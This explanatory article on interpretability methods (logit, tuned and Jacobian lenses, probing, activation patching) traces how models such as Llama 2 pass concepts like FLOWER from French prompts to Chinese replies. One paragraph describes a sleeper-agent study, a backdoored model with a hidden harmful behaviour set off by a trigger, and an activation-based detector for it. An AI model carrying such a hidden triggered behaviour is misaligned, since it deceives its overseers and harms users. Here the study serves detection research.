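# Tracing how a language model's activations carry meaning from a prompt to a reply in another language

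## From a prompt in one language to a reply in another

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most models handle many languages, so a user can enter a French word and get its Chinese equivalent. To produce the reply, the model performs dozens of layers of arithmetic on long lists of numbers, which are not in French, Chinese or any other language. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies a network's internal computations to explain its behaviour, have developed several methods for following a meaning through these layers. The methods produce a trace, a layer-by-layer account of what the numbers represent and how they lead to the reply.

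### The "fleur" prompt

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, asked whether models that learned mostly from English text use English as a pivot language, a language through which a system passes when it translates between two others. They worked with Llama 2, a family of models from Meta whose training text was 89.7 per cent English and only 0.13 per cent Chinese. One of their prompts gives the model four finished French–Chinese pairs: "vertu" with 德 (virtue), "siège" with 座 (seat), "neige" with 雪 (snow) and "montagne" with 山 (mountain). A fifth line breaks off where the Chinese word should begin:

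> Français: "fleur" - 中文: "

中文 means "Chinese", and the correct continuation is 花, "flower". Researchers call this a few-shot prompt because it gives a few solved examples followed by one to complete. It contains no instruction to translate. The input language is French and the output language is Chinese. The meaning that "fleur", "flower" and 花 share is a concept, written in capitals as FLOWER to distinguish it from the word in any one language.

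### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model works on tokens, the entries of a fixed vocabulary of words, word fragments, characters and bytes. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. A program called a tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, and the model looks up a learned vector for each one. In the smallest Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters (learned weights), each vector holds 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers.

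The vector keeps its length the whole way up. Each layer computes an update and adds it to what was already there. If hᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is the vector at token position i after layer j, then

> hᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ = hᵢ⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾ + fⱼ(h₁⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾, …, hᵢ⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾)

where fⱼ is the layer's output, which depends on the vectors at position i and at every earlier position. The vector at one position after one layer is an activation. The running vector at a position, to which every layer adds, is the residual stream. Since the updates simply accumulate, the activation after layer 20 equals the starting vector plus twenty layers' outputs, and researchers can therefore ask how much any single component put in.

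Each layer has two main parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as having different roles. Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it gives every earlier position a weight based on how well the current position's "query" vector matches the earlier position's "key" vector, then adds in a weighted mix of information from those earlier positions. The MLP transforms the information at each position separately.

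The last token of the "fleur" prompt is a quotation mark, whose starting vector contains no information about flowers or Chinese. Attention therefore has to bring the information needed to produce 花 to that position from earlier ones.

The last position is also where the prediction happens. The model multiplies the final activation there by the unembedding matrix U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the scores are z = Uh, so a token scores highly when its row points in the same direction as the activation. The softmax function then turns scores into probabilities:

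> P(t) = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

A token that scores two points higher than another is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. Middle-layer activations have the same number of entries as final ones, so a researcher can apply U to them too and read off words, a shortcut known as the logit lens.

### Words in pieces

A word is often more than one token, although this account has so far treated it as one. Llama 2 can write 花 as a single token or as three bytes. "Flower" is also a single token, but the vocabulary contains "f", "fl" and "flow" too, any of which could start the word. Wendler and colleagues chose Chinese words that each had a single token. When they translated the list, 55 per cent of the French words had a single token, as did 43 per cent of the German words, 13 per cent of the Russian words and one Estonian word in 99.

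A fragment usually means little by itself, so the model has to combine the fragments before it can do much with the word. Researchers call this detokenization, a term that goes back to Elhage and colleagues (2022). *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reports that they found neurons that responded to "Libertarian" although the tokenizer had split it into "Libert" and "arian". *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found signs of the same process in early to middle layers, both for words the tokenizer always splits and for single-token words that the experimenters split on purpose.

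In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied how the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 combines the pieces of a split word. They forced single-token English words into two pieces and measured how close the activation at the second piece came, near the end of the network, to the one the intact word produces. It came close for "poor", split into "po" and "or", but not for "error", split into "err" and "or". The two words share their last piece, so any difference must come from the first. Copying one vector, the output of the second layer's attention, from the "poor" run into the "error" run closed 53 per cent of the gap to a good rendering of "poor". For pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output did almost nothing, but copying the same layer's MLP output closed 53 per cent of the gap. So attention carries a signal from the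 earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the later one.

This division of labour appears in all twelve models tested, within roughly the first 6 to 30 per cent of their layers. When reassembly fails, the model can predict the wrong continuation. After "advance" plus "d", Llama 2 predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word such as "draft" or "diet". However, the method needs a single-token version of each word for comparison, and the words were all English. It remains unclear whether the same mechanism handles words that never have a single token, which is the normal case in Estonian.

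### What a trace of 花 has to explain

To produce this one-character reply, the model had to get from "fleur" to the concept FLOWER, work out the task, and choose Chinese as the output language. The label 中文 and the four finished lines both indicate Chinese.

A trace also has to include the task, which is easy to overlook. Besides the translation prompt, Wendler and colleagues used one in which both columns are Chinese, so the model only has to repeat 花, and another in which the model fills the gap in a sentence describing something people give as a gift and find in gardens. The answer is 花 in all three cases, so a trace that followed only FLOWER and "Chinese" would look the same whether the model was translating, copying or filling the gap.

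The model must then select a particular token, because a concept doesn't determine a word. Languages have synonyms, and even 花 can be written either as its own token or as a sequence of byte tokens. By the end of the computation, one row of U must score higher than the other 31,999.

An explanation must cover all four of these ingredients, but the model may not store them separately. Experiments are needed to find out how the activations divide them up.

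### Present, readable, used

A researcher who says that a middle-layer activation "contains" FLOWER could mean any of three things. The information may be *present*, meaning that the activation differs depending on whether the prompt was about a flower. It may be *readable* by a given method, such as a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict a labelled property from activations. Or later layers may *use* the information, so that changing it would change the reply.

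A model's activations can be expected to contain information about the prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in models of Llama 2's general type, different prompts almost surely produce different final activations at the last position. The exceptions require parameter values that random initialisation followed by ordinary training has zero probability of reaching. The researchers also compared activations from 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two alike in any model or layer tested. Given the activations at every position of one layer of GPT-2 Small, an older and much smaller model, their algorithm recovered 20-token prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average.

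So the activation at that closing quotation mark almost certainly identifies the entire prompt, including "fleur", and anybody with a French dictionary could then work out FLOWER. But the translation, which is the interesting part, would come from the dictionary. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes the same distinction, in that exactly one input fits the activations but computing that input is difficult.

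How readable information is therefore depends on its format. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the retina, whose signals carry an object's identity in a form that needs much more processing before a simple decoder can pick it out.

A toy activation of three numbers, each +1 or −1, shows that a linear probe can detect information the later layers don't use and fail to detect information they do use. The activation encodes in two ways whether the input language is French or German. The first two numbers are equal for French and unequal for German. The third is +1 for French and −1 for German. A linear probe, which compares a weighted sum with a threshold, can identify the language perfectly from the third number. It can't do so from the first two alone, because no weighted sum of them puts both equal pairs on one side of a threshold and both unequal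 pairs on the other. If the later layers compare the first two numbers and give the third a weight of zero, the first two determine the reply, and the number the probe relies on has no effect on it.

Real networks also encode information that their task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task, yet probes still recovered it with about 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When the starting vectors were random, accuracy fell to between 60 and 63 per cent.

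Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that probe accuracy did not reliably show which activations affected the answer in one small vision model that counts shapes. In the last layers, probes read the count from activations at the shapes' positions with over 90 per cent accuracy, but replacing those activations did not change the answer. Probes did poorly in the middle layers, but copying one shape's activation there from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2.

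That is a very small network doing a visual task, but the first of these mismatches also appears in a language model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a language model's activations into sparse features, which are learned directions that are each active on few inputs. Some features both weighed heavily in a probe and strongly affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Removing those features flipped the answer far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on.

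Philosophers disagree about which of these claims justifies the word "representation". Harding's 2023 criteria, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, require that the system use the information for the task at hand. Baker and colleagues accept looser and stricter senses for different research purposes. The disagreement is harmless as long as researchers who have shown only that FLOWER can be read from the activations don't write as if the model used it.

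### Changing an activation and running the model again

To test whether a model uses the information in an activation, a researcher has to intervene by rerunning the model on the same prompt, overwriting the activation at a chosen layer and position, and letting the remaining layers compute as usual. Barez and colleagues define the effect of an intervention as M(original run) − M(changed run), where M is a number taken from the output, such as the score of 花 minus the score of 山.

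A second prompt could swap "fleur" and "montagne", so that the expected reply is 山. In a procedure called activation patching, a researcher could copy the last position's activation after some middle layer from the model's run on this prompt into its run on the original. If the reply changes from 花 to 山, the copied activation carried something that the later layers use. Because both prompts ask for a translation into Chinese, the difference probably concerns the concept rather than the language or the task.

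*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a component's causal relevance, which an intervention can establish directly, from its causal role, meaning what the component does. Several accounts of that role may predict the same change in the reply, so the change alone may not show which account is correct. A failed intervention is also ambiguous, since later components can partly make up for the loss of an earlier one.

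### Why researchers trace the passage

One reason is that models do not work equally well in all languages. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) asked five models the same questions about the same articles, changing only the language of the articles. Scores across 16 languages averaged about 17 per cent below those for English. The models always answered in English, so the loss came from understanding the text, not from writing the reply. Languages with fewer digital resources tended to have larger gaps. The gap had no conclusive association with how finely the tokenizer splits a language, which is evidence against word splitting as the only cause.

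Translation is improving. In *M-GATE* (2026), average scores for low-resource languages, those with little digital text, rose from 0.33 to 0.51 across successive model releases. The best recent models reached about 0.74, compared with an average of 0.85 for high-resource languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), which sends text through a sequence of languages and back, still found that Gemini-3-Flash's score dropped from 93.0 on high-resource sequences to 79.4 on low-resource ones. These scores measure how much is lost in translation, but they don't distinguish a failure to form a concept from a failure to produce the word for it.

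Models also reply in the wrong language, a fault called language confusion, which *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) illustrates with a model that defaults to English when the user asked for another language. *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on prompts that mixed Korean and English. Even on the simpler prompts, the models replied in the language that human annotators expected only 61 to 86 per cent of the time, and most of the errors were the opposite kind, non-English replies when annotators expected English. All five models were nearly perfect when the prompt named the language, so they had failed to infer which language to use, though they were able to write it.

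When a model replies in the wrong language, its final token scores sometimes show that a word in the right language was close to being chosen. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined the points at which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was liable to switch languages. A wrong-language token ranked first 56.74 per cent of the time, but a token in the right language was among the top three in 99.29 per cent of cases. Finding out why the right-language token ranked lower requires examining earlier layers.

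The remaining reason is safety, because a model may represent something that it does not say, and a monitor that reads activations might detect it. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. The experimenters took the average difference between activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. Projecting new activations onto that direction separated triggered from normal prompts with a score above 99 per cent, on a measure where chance gives 50. Such a detector needs the information to be present and readable in the activations, but it works whether or not later layers use that direction. Whether a detector built from English questions would also work on a Chinese prompt depends on how similar the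 model's activations for the same concept are in the two languages.

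## Reading intermediate activations as words with the logit lens

The logit lens takes an activation from the middle of the network and applies the model's output step, which normally runs only after the last layer. This gives a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Wendler and colleagues applied the lens to the smallest Llama 2 on the "fleur" prompt, which contains no English. "Flower" scored highest in intermediate layers, and 花 scored highest at the end.

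The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the method before that experiment, in 2020, with GPT-2. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023), nostalgebraist found that the predictions decoded from successive layers moved fairly steadily towards the model's final prediction.

### Applying the output step early

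The final scores depend on whatever the remaining layers add. Let h⁽ʲ⁾ be the last position's activation after layer j, and let m be the number of layers. In the formulation of Belrose and colleagues, the final scores are

> z = U · norm(h⁽ʲ⁾ + fⱼ₊₁ + fⱼ₊₂ + … + fₘ)

where U is the unembedding matrix and each f is the output of one remaining layer. The lens sets all of those outputs to zero:

> lens scores = U · norm(h⁽ʲ⁾)

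Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, as in an ordinary run. The lens needs no training or labelled data, and at the last layer it reproduces the model's prediction.

The function norm rescales activations. In Llama 2 it divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which gives every activation the same length, about 90 in the largest model. Dividing by one number can't change which token ranks first, but it does change how far ahead that token is. Probabilities from different papers are therefore hard to compare, because researchers treat this step differently. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, include it in their definition of the plain lens, while *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025), a study of one multilingual model, reads the residual stream before normalization.

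The method assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates, so a direction that stands for "flower" after layer 80 also stands for it after layer 45. Training does not enforce this, because the model applies U only to the last activation. But each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* credits these additive connections with making the lens a reasonable approximation in late layers. The approximation gets worse towards the early layers.

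### The experiment on Llama 2

Llama 2 suited the question of whether a model pivots through English because its training text was mostly English but still included many tokens in other languages. The full training set had two trillion tokens, so even the tiny Chinese share came to 2.6 billion.

The lens returns probabilities for tokens, which don't always identify a language because many tokens belong to several. For example, "an" is common in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues dealt with this by writing prompts with one obvious next word and choosing words whose first token identifies the language.

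They found 139 Chinese words, mostly nouns, that had their own token in Llama 2's vocabulary and an English translation that also had its own token. They then translated the list into German, French and Russian and dropped every word that began with the same token as its English counterpart. For example, they dropped the French "photographier" because it starts with "photo", as "photograph" does. This left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. French probably lost the most words because English has borrowed so many from it.

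Using single-token words matters because the lens only ranks candidates for the next token. If 花 didn't have its own token, it would start with a byte that about four thousand other characters share, so a high score for that byte would be weak evidence of FLOWER.

The researchers used these words to build translation, repetition and gap-filling (cloze) prompts. For the cloze prompts, GPT-4 wrote an English sentence about each word, and the translation service DeepL translated it into the other languages. Each cloze prompt included two solved examples before the one to complete. The models had 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

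For each layer, they read two numbers at the last position. The "probability of Chinese" is the lens's probability for the token 花 plus its probability for the first of the three bytes that can also spell the character. The "probability of English" is the total for every token that could start "flower", with or without a leading space. The names are a little misleading, because each number measures the probability of only one word. Probability assigned to "rose", for example, counts toward neither, so the two numbers don't have to add up to one.

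### English before Chinese

For translation into Chinese, the researchers ran 353 prompts with German, French or Russian input. In the first half of the layers, neither the correct Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined, while the Chinese word's probability rose slowly. The Chinese word eventually became more probable than the English one, and its probability jumped in the last five layers.

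This order appeared in all three model sizes and in the cloze task. The cloze result is more striking because the prompt and the reply are both in Chinese, so the model has nothing to translate.

In the translation readings, the correct word in the input language (German, French or Russian) had a probability of zero at every layer, so no layer predicted "fleur" as the next token. The activations still carried information about "fleur", since an activation almost always identifies its prompt.

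English also came first when the output language was German, French or Russian, and when the model was Mistral-7B, which comes from a different developer. The smallest Llama 2 translated into Estonian much less reliably, but when it succeeded, the lens again showed English words before Estonian ones. On the Estonian cloze task, it never produced the right word at the last layer, though the right word was slightly more probable in the intermediate layers, where the lens mostly showed English.

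A measure that follows one word can't distinguish a rise in the probability of "flower" from a rise in the probability of English words generally. To look at more of the vocabulary, Wendler and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map for German-to-Chinese translation in the largest model, placing each activation near the tokens that the lens gave a high probability. The calculation used no language labels, but the English tokens formed one cluster and the Chinese tokens another. Across the layers, the activations moved through the English cluster and ended in the Chinese one. This suggests that an activation that favoured the right English word also favoured other English words.

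The exception was repeating a Chinese word, where the Chinese word rose alongside the English one or even ahead of it. German, French and Russian kept the English-first order when the model repeated a word, though less clearly than in the other tasks. Wendler and colleagues suggest that tokenization explains the difference, because all of their Chinese words were single tokens and most of their Russian words were not.

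Their own Estonian test counts against this. Estonian words were almost never single tokens, but Estonian still overtook English in the intermediate layers during the repetition task, as Chinese did. Copying may depend less on meaning, since a model can repeat a string of word fragments without processing their meaning, but that would not explain why English came first when the model repeated German and Russian words.

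### Token energy and the three phases

Wendler and colleagues used the language probabilities, along with two further measures describing the lens's output and the activation as a whole, to divide the 80 layers of the largest model into three phases.

The first measure, entropy, shows how spread out a layer's probabilities are. An entropy of n bits corresponds to a choice among 2ⁿ equally likely tokens. With 32,000 tokens, the maximum is about 15 bits, reached when every token has the same probability.

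The second is token energy, which estimates how much of an activation points in directions that matter for the next token. To compute it, take the cosine of the angle between the activation and each token's row of U, square it, and average over the vocabulary. Squaring makes a row that points the opposite way count as much as one that points the same way. Then divide by the same average taken between token rows, and take the square root:

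> E(h) = √( average of cos²(h, uₜ) / average of cos²(uₛ, uₜ) )

Here uₛ and uₜ are rows of U. An activation at right angles to every row would score 0, while the token rows themselves average about 100 per cent. These are the results for translation into Chinese:

| Phase | Layers | Entropy | Token energy | More probable language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20 per cent | neither |
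| 2 | 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20 per cent | English |
| 3 | 71–80 | low | rises from 20 to 30 per cent | Chinese |

In the second phase, the lens gives one token a high probability even though most of the activation points elsewhere, because small differences in cosine produce large differences in probability. Activations have a length of about 90 and token rows an average length of 1.52, so a score is roughly 137 times the cosine between them. A token whose cosine is only 0.05 higher than another's scores almost 7 points more, which makes it over 900 times as probable. A small component in a token's direction is therefore enough to rank it first, and the rest of the activation can hold other information.

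Wendler and colleagues interpret the phases as stages of processing. In the first, the model combines fragments into words and larger units, and the activation is mostly unrelated to the next token. In the second, the activation lies in what they call a "concept space", near all the tokens that could express the concept and nearest to the English ones, because so much of the training data was in English. In the third, the model selects a word in the output language and discards information it no longer needs, which would account for the jump in token energy.

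The measurements are consistent with this account but don't prove it. An activation with low token energy can hold a lot of other information, but we can't tell from the low energy whether that information is a concept, a record of the prompt or something else. Researchers also disagree about whether an English-leaning concept space would mean that the model works in English.

### An example with three coordinates

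A toy model with invented numbers shows how an English word can come first without any English step. It simplifies a sketch by Wendler and colleagues. Each activation has three coordinates:

- *Language* is negative for English and positive for Chinese.
- *Concept* is positive for FLOWER and negative for CAR.
- *Context* holds information from the prompt, such as the fact that the reply should be in Chinese.

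This example uses a three-token vocabulary and ignores normalization. The middle activation is (0, 1, 3) and the late one is (1, 1, 0). A token's score is the sum of the products of matching coordinates in its row and the activation. For "flower" and the middle activation, the score is (−1 × 0) + (2 × 1) + (0 × 3) = 2.

| Token | Row of U | Middle score | Middle probability | Late score | Late probability |
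|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flower | (−1, 2, 0) | 2 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 花 | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.27 | 3 | 0.88 |
| car | (−1, −2, 0) | −2 | 0.01 | −3 | 0.00 |

The middle activation has a language coordinate of 0, so it is no more English than Chinese. "Flower" scores higher only because its row has the larger concept coordinate, 2 against 1. The remaining layers add (1, 0, −3) to produce the late activation. This moves the language coordinate towards Chinese and clears the context coordinate, without changing the concept coordinate. The model never produces the English word and then translates it.

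A model that did take an English step might pass through (−1, 2, 3), which is the row for "flower" plus the same context. The lens would rank the three tokens in the same order as before, but with a probability of 0.99 for "flower". The ranking therefore can't distinguish the two cases. The probability could distinguish them in the toy model, but in a real network nobody knows in advance what probability an English step would produce.

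The context coordinate is the largest entry in the middle activation, but it has no effect on any score because every row has a 0 there. Changing it from 3 to −3 would not change the readout, even if the later layers used that coordinate to choose Chinese.

### Information outside the output directions

No direction in the real Llama 2 is quite as invisible as the toy context coordinate. The largest model's token rows span all 8,192 dimensions, but unevenly. Half of their variance lies in a quarter of the principal components, the directions in which the rows vary most. Other models have directions with almost no effect on the scores. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found about a dozen such directions among GPT-2's 768 dimensions, along with neurons that write almost exclusively to them. Those neurons make the activation longer without directly changing any token's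 score. Normalization then shrinks the activation's components in all other directions, which makes the model's prediction less confident.

*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) examined the part of the activation that the logit lens is most likely to miss. It linked these "dark" directions to attention sinks, tokens that receive large amounts of attention from other positions. Later work found that the dark directions have other functions too. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) defined the dark part as the 5 per cent of directions with the weakest effect on the scores, and tested what happens when it goes wrong.

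Kuleshova and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 again, a repetition that models normally copy almost perfectly. When they swapped the dark parts of activations between different sequences, over four consecutive layers at a time, copying accuracy fell by up to 95 per cent. As a control, they swapped other directions, chosen to damage ordinary text prediction by the same amount, and copying stayed largely intact.

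They also gave Qwen3-8B passages containing a false fact, and it preferred the passage's answer to the true one in 88 per cent of cases. Shuffling the dark parts between positions in layers 20 to 23 lowered this to 22 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the control. The shuffling had almost no effect on questions that the model had to answer from memory. The effects in Llama-3.1-8B were smaller, and none of the tests involved translation. Still, the "fleur" prompt also depends on context, because the model has to get both the word and the task from earlier tokens, and the lens could miss much of that information.

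Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, proposes that a network keeps so much information out of the output directions to protect its predictions. Attention mixes vectors from many positions, and if those vectors pointed towards output tokens, the mixing would blur one position's prediction into another's. Oskin trained several small 12-layer models and found that what attention added was between 75 and 96 degrees away from the final prediction at every layer. Turning the vectors that attention mixes slightly towards the output directions did 64 to 84 times as much damage as turning them by the same amount in a random direction. When Oskin removed the mixing between positions, this difference almost disappeared. It is not yet known whether the explanation holds for large multilingual models, but it gives a reason to expect any transformer to keep information out of the output directions.

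### Readable words and used words

The opposite error is to assume that the model uses whatever the lens shows. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that a token that ranks first at layer 10 may disappear by the final layer because later layers overwrite it. Barez and colleagues treat a decoded token as, at most, information that somebody could recover from the activation.

This applies to the English phase in Llama 2. Wendler and colleagues read the activations but did not change them, so their results show that "flower" is readable in the middle layers, but not whether the model would still answer 花 if someone removed whatever makes "flower" score highly. Newer studies often combine the lens with an intervention. For example, *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) uses it alongside activation patching in three models.

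### The choice of candidate words

A language's share of the probability also depends on which words the researcher counts. Suppose the toy vocabulary had two more Chinese tokens for FLOWER, each with the same row as 花. The middle activation, still (0, 1, 3), would then give the three Chinese tokens a combined probability of 0.52, against 0.47 for "flower". A researcher who counted only 花 would report 0.17 for Chinese and conclude that English was much more probable.

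For each language, *Do Llamas Work in English?* takes one word and counts the probability of every token that could begin it. Counting "f" toward "flower" includes some probability that belongs to other words starting with f, just as the first byte of 花 is shared with many other characters. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* instead adds up the probabilities of synonyms in 13 languages and applies a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches. Including synonyms makes it less likely that a concept is missed because the model uses another word for it. But a threshold can hide a language whose words have low probability, as Chinese words seem to have for much of the second phase in Llama 2.

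Even a fitting word from the lens can have more than one meaning. In an example from He and colleagues, "bug" has one row in U for both the insect and the software fault. On a prompt about a programmer filing a report, the lens in the small model Qwen3.5-2B scored "bug" far above "insect", but the score did not show which sense was responsible. The researchers had to split the row into learned components to find that software-related ones contributed most. Likewise, 花 can mean "flower" or "to spend". Conversely, the translations "flower" and 花 have separate rows, so a list of top tokens can fail to show the meaning they share.

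### Unreliable readings in early layers

The first 40 layers of the largest Llama 2 gave almost uniform probabilities. The model may not have computed the answer by then, or it may have made progress in a format that U can't decode.

There is good evidence that the format is often the problem. Belrose and colleagues found that the lens failed to produce sensible predictions for several models, including GPT-Neo and BLOOM. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token. On the "fleur" prompt, the top token would then be a quotation mark, which gives no information about whether the activation represents flowers.

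They give two reasons. The first is that setting the remaining layers' outputs to zero is arbitrary, because those outputs may have a non-zero average that the model relies on as a fixed offset. The second is that the directions in which activations vary drift from layer to layer, so decoding an earlier activation with U may give misleading results.

The lens is also biased, which matters when comparing languages. Belrose and colleagues averaged its probabilities over a lot of text and compared them with the final layer's averages. If an intermediate layer were merely less certain, the two averages should be about the same. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B they differed by 4 to 5 bits, because the lens consistently gave some tokens too much probability and others too little. By comparison, the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

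That study did not measure whether the bias favours English. If it does in Llama 2, it could help "flower" rank above 花. But it could not easily explain why "flower" appears on a prompt about flowers and a different English word appears on a prompt about snow. The possible bias therefore casts less doubt on the finding that the middle layers encode the right meaning than on the finding that they lean towards English.

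*The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, responds to the problem by using the lens only on the last ten layers. This precaution is sensible, but it leaves out the layers where the concept presumably forms. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) shows how much this can miss. When a model completed a "best of times" prompt with "worst", the plain logit lens revealed the relevant computation only in layers 9 to 11, while a lens with a trained correction detected it six layers earlier.

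Only part of the delay comes from the lens. In Oskin's small models, the final answer reached the top rank and stayed there from layer 9.2 of 12 on average, and at 39 per cent of positions it did so only at the last layer. If the earlier layers had already held the answer in a different orientation, a rotation should have accounted for most of the change in the activations over the final layers. The best-fitting rotation accounted for only 38 per cent, so the late layers had added much of the answer.

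Corrected methods such as the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens recover meaningful words from earlier layers, but a correction can hide what a researcher is looking for. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to reproduce the model's final prediction, so it would have tended to decode an English intermediate stage as Chinese.

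## Corrected lenses and written descriptions of activations

The logit lens treats a middle activation as if the remaining layers did nothing to it. A corrected lens estimates what those layers usually do and applies the estimate before the output step. Researchers estimate this in different ways, and the resulting lenses can show different languages as dominant in the same middle layer. In a newer method, researchers train a language model to describe an activation in full sentences. Such a description can express ideas that no single token names, but parts of it may be false.

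### The tuned lens

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a trained correction for each layer. For an activation h after layer j,

> tuned lens scores = U · norm(Aⱼh + bⱼ)

The matrix Aⱼ can turn and stretch the activation, which helps with directions that change from layer to layer. The vector bⱼ is the same for every prompt and stands in for the average output of the skipped layers. Researchers train the lens by running the model on a lot of text and adjusting only Aⱼ and bⱼ, not the model, until the lens's probabilities are as close as possible to the model's final ones.

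Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because training it to match the final prediction can hide an English stage. The three-coordinate toy model illustrates how large this effect can be. Its middle activation was (0, 1, 3), where the coordinates represent language, concept and context, and the context value of 3 meant that the reply should be in Chinese. The logit lens did not use the context value and gave "flower" a probability of 0.72. But across many training prompts, a high context value goes with a Chinese final word, and a tuned lens can learn this correlation. If it adds half the context value to the language value, the activation becomes (1.5, 1, 3). The scores are then 0.5 for "flower", 4 for 花 and −3.5 for "car", which gives 花 a probability of about 0.97.

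The tuned lens decodes information that the activation did contain, namely that the reply should be in Chinese. But a researcher who used only this lens would report that the middle layer favours Chinese, while one who used only the logit lens would report that it favours English.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect in a real model, the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they compared lenses, they found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output. For one question, the model reached the answer "red" through the intermediate step "Mars". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38 per cent of the way through the layers, whereas the logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in later layers. On a multilingual prompt about opposites, the logit lens showed "opposite", then "big" or "large",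 then the Chinese answer. "Big" appeared in some of the tuned lens's lists, but below its predictions of the output.

They also found that in the first third of the layers, the fitted matrix Aⱼ had almost no effect. Nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from bⱼ, which doesn't depend on the prompt. A sensible-looking word from an early layer may therefore reflect what text is usually like rather than what this activation contains. Skipping ahead might also explain the earlier finding that a trained correction detected "worst" six layers before the plain logit lens did. "Worst" was the model's final answer, so the correction might have guessed it.

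### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published the Jacobian lens, a correction designed to measure how an activation affects the output without being trained to predict the output.

Imagine adding a tiny vector δ to the activation at position t after layer j. The change passes through the remaining layers, and attention also carries it to later positions. At position t′, which can be t itself or any later one, the final activation changes by approximately

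> J · δ, where J = ∂h_final(t′) / ∂hⱼ(t)

J is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. If the entry in row 5 and column 9 is 0.2, a small increase in the ninth coordinate of the middle activation raises the fifth coordinate of the final activation by 0.2 times that amount. Multiplying the change in the final activation by U gives the change in token scores.

That matrix describes one prompt and one pair of positions, so it mixes two things: the model's general tendency to put a concept into words, and whatever the current prompt requires the model to do with it. In a question about how many legs a spider has, strengthening SPIDER raises the score of "8". In most other texts it has no such effect, but it does make the word "spider" more likely sooner or later. Gurnee and colleagues separated the two by averaging:

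> J̄ⱼ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂hⱼ(t)

The average runs over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like the model's pretraining data. The readout then replaces all the remaining layers with this one matrix:

> Jacobian lens probabilities = softmax(U · norm(J̄ⱼh))

If J̄ⱼ were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens. Each row of UJ̄ⱼ is a "lens vector" for one token, a direction that on average makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text.

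The toy model can illustrate the effect of averaging. Its later layers raised the language value by 1 for a context value of 3, a rate of one third. If they do this in only one text in ten, because most texts involve no choice of language, the average rate is one thirtieth. That adds only 0.1 to the language value of (0, 1, 3).

| Lens | Language value | flower | 花 | car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
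| Jacobian | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Tuned | 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.00 |

If the later layers used the context value in the same way in every text, the average rate would be one third, and the Jacobian lens would give 花 a probability of 0.88. So this lens can also read ahead when the later steps are the same across most contexts, though averaging makes that less likely.

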